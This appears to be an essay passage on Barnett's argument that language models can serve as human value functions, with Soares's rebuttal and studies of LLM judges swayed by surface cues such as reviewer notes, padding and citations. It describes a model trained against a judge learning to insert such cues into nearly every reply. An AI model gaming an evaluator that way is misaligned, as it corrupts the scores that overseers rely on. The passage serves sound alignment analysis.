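A traditional worry about advanced AI is that human values are too complex to specify. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) illustrated it with a person who wishes for their mother to be farther from the centre of a burning building. The person wants her to survive, preferably without terrible burns, but a system that fulfils the wish literally could throw her out of the building. Each correction to the wish leaves out something else that people care about.

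Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that language models had made this problem look easier. The argument has three main steps:

1. MIRI researchers expected it to be hard to specify a function that rates outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would.
2. GPT-4 usually gives reasonable answers to ethical questions, and people can read those answers.
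3. Developers will therefore soon be able to ask a model whether an outcome is good or bad, and use its answers as an adequate "human value function".

The second step requires a model to report human values honestly as well as understand them, because a model that lied about them or stayed silent couldn't be used to rate outcomes. The argument doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett goes further and treats GPT-4's apparently ethical behaviour as evidence that alignment generalises well, while accepting that the model might only be predicting human morality. Barnett also cites as support the idea that evaluating something is usually easier than producing it.

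Nate Soares, also of MIRI, disputes the history. In a comment that Barnett quotes, he recalls people saying that an AI could of course work out what humans value, and that the hard part was making it care. Barnett agrees that caring is a separate problem but points to earlier MIRI writing that treats specification as difficult too. In 2016, for example, Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task".

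They also disagree about how good the function has to be. An ordinary person's answers may differ from what people would want if they knew more and thought longer, an ideal that Yudkowsky calls coherent extrapolated volition. Barnett considers this an aspiration, not the minimum needed to avoid disaster. Another objection is that a function can give sensible answers to ordinary questions and still be a poor target for a powerful optimiser, which will search for unusual cases where the function gives the wrong answer.

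### From knowing a norm to scoring by it

Errors caused by surface cues threaten the step from giving reasonable answers to serving as a value function. Suppose two texts, *x* and *x′*, describe the same outcome in different words. A value function *V* that depends only on the outcome must satisfy

*V*(*x*) = *V*(*x′*)

A judge that scores *x′* higher because of an apology or a note about reviewers fails this condition. It may still have learned the relevant norm, as GPT-4o-mini seemed to have when it followed its rule about false refusals in most but not all cases.

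Zhu and Lazar provide further evidence that missing knowledge isn't the main problem. They had models write grading criteria for 100 moral dilemmas and compared these with philosophers' criteria. Llama-3.1-8B's criteria covered 86% of what the philosophers had included, but its written analyses of the same dilemmas scored only 54%. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 89% and 71%. The coverage figures may be generous, because a list only has to mention a consideration, not weigh it against others, and a language-model judge decided whether it did. Even so, Llama-3.1-8B could list most of the considerations in a moral problem, yet in Xu and colleagues' experiments it took points off an answer because of a note about other reviewers.

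Barnett's standard is the judgement of an ordinary person, so some of these errors don't count against Barnett, because people make them too. For example, people also miss errors in confident prose. Errors that people don't share are more damaging. Being swayed by the notes about reviewers seems to be one of these, because the notes barely affected human ratings of the same answers.

How much an error matters also depends on who chooses the texts. If a cue misleads a judge 2% of the time, the judge may still be good enough for someone with an ordinary question. But a model trained to maximise the judge's score can learn to add the cue to nearly every reply. Cue errors therefore support the objection about optimisers more than they support the claim that human values are too complex for a model to learn.

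Defenders of Barnett's argument can reply that these errors are measurable, shrinking and often fixed by a clearer question. The point about measurement is strong, because developers can find many of these faults with simple tests before they rely on a judge, whereas in the story of the wish the fault shows only after the wish has come true.

Judges from 2026 were less swayed than earlier ones by some cues, such as answer order, but they were more swayed by padding and citations, which offset most of the gains. The claim that the errors are shrinking is therefore only partly right.

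A clearer question helped GPT-4o-mini a great deal, but someone had to find the wording that worked. The developer also has to decide whether a condolence or an expression of doubt should count, which brings back a small part of the specification problem. This is still far easier than writing out human values by hand. Two sentences of plain English corrected most of GPT-4o-mini's errors with the token refusal, and they could only work because the model already had a usable concept of harm. But the experiment used only fixed passages, so it doesn't show how well that concept would hold up against an optimiser that could try millions of passages.
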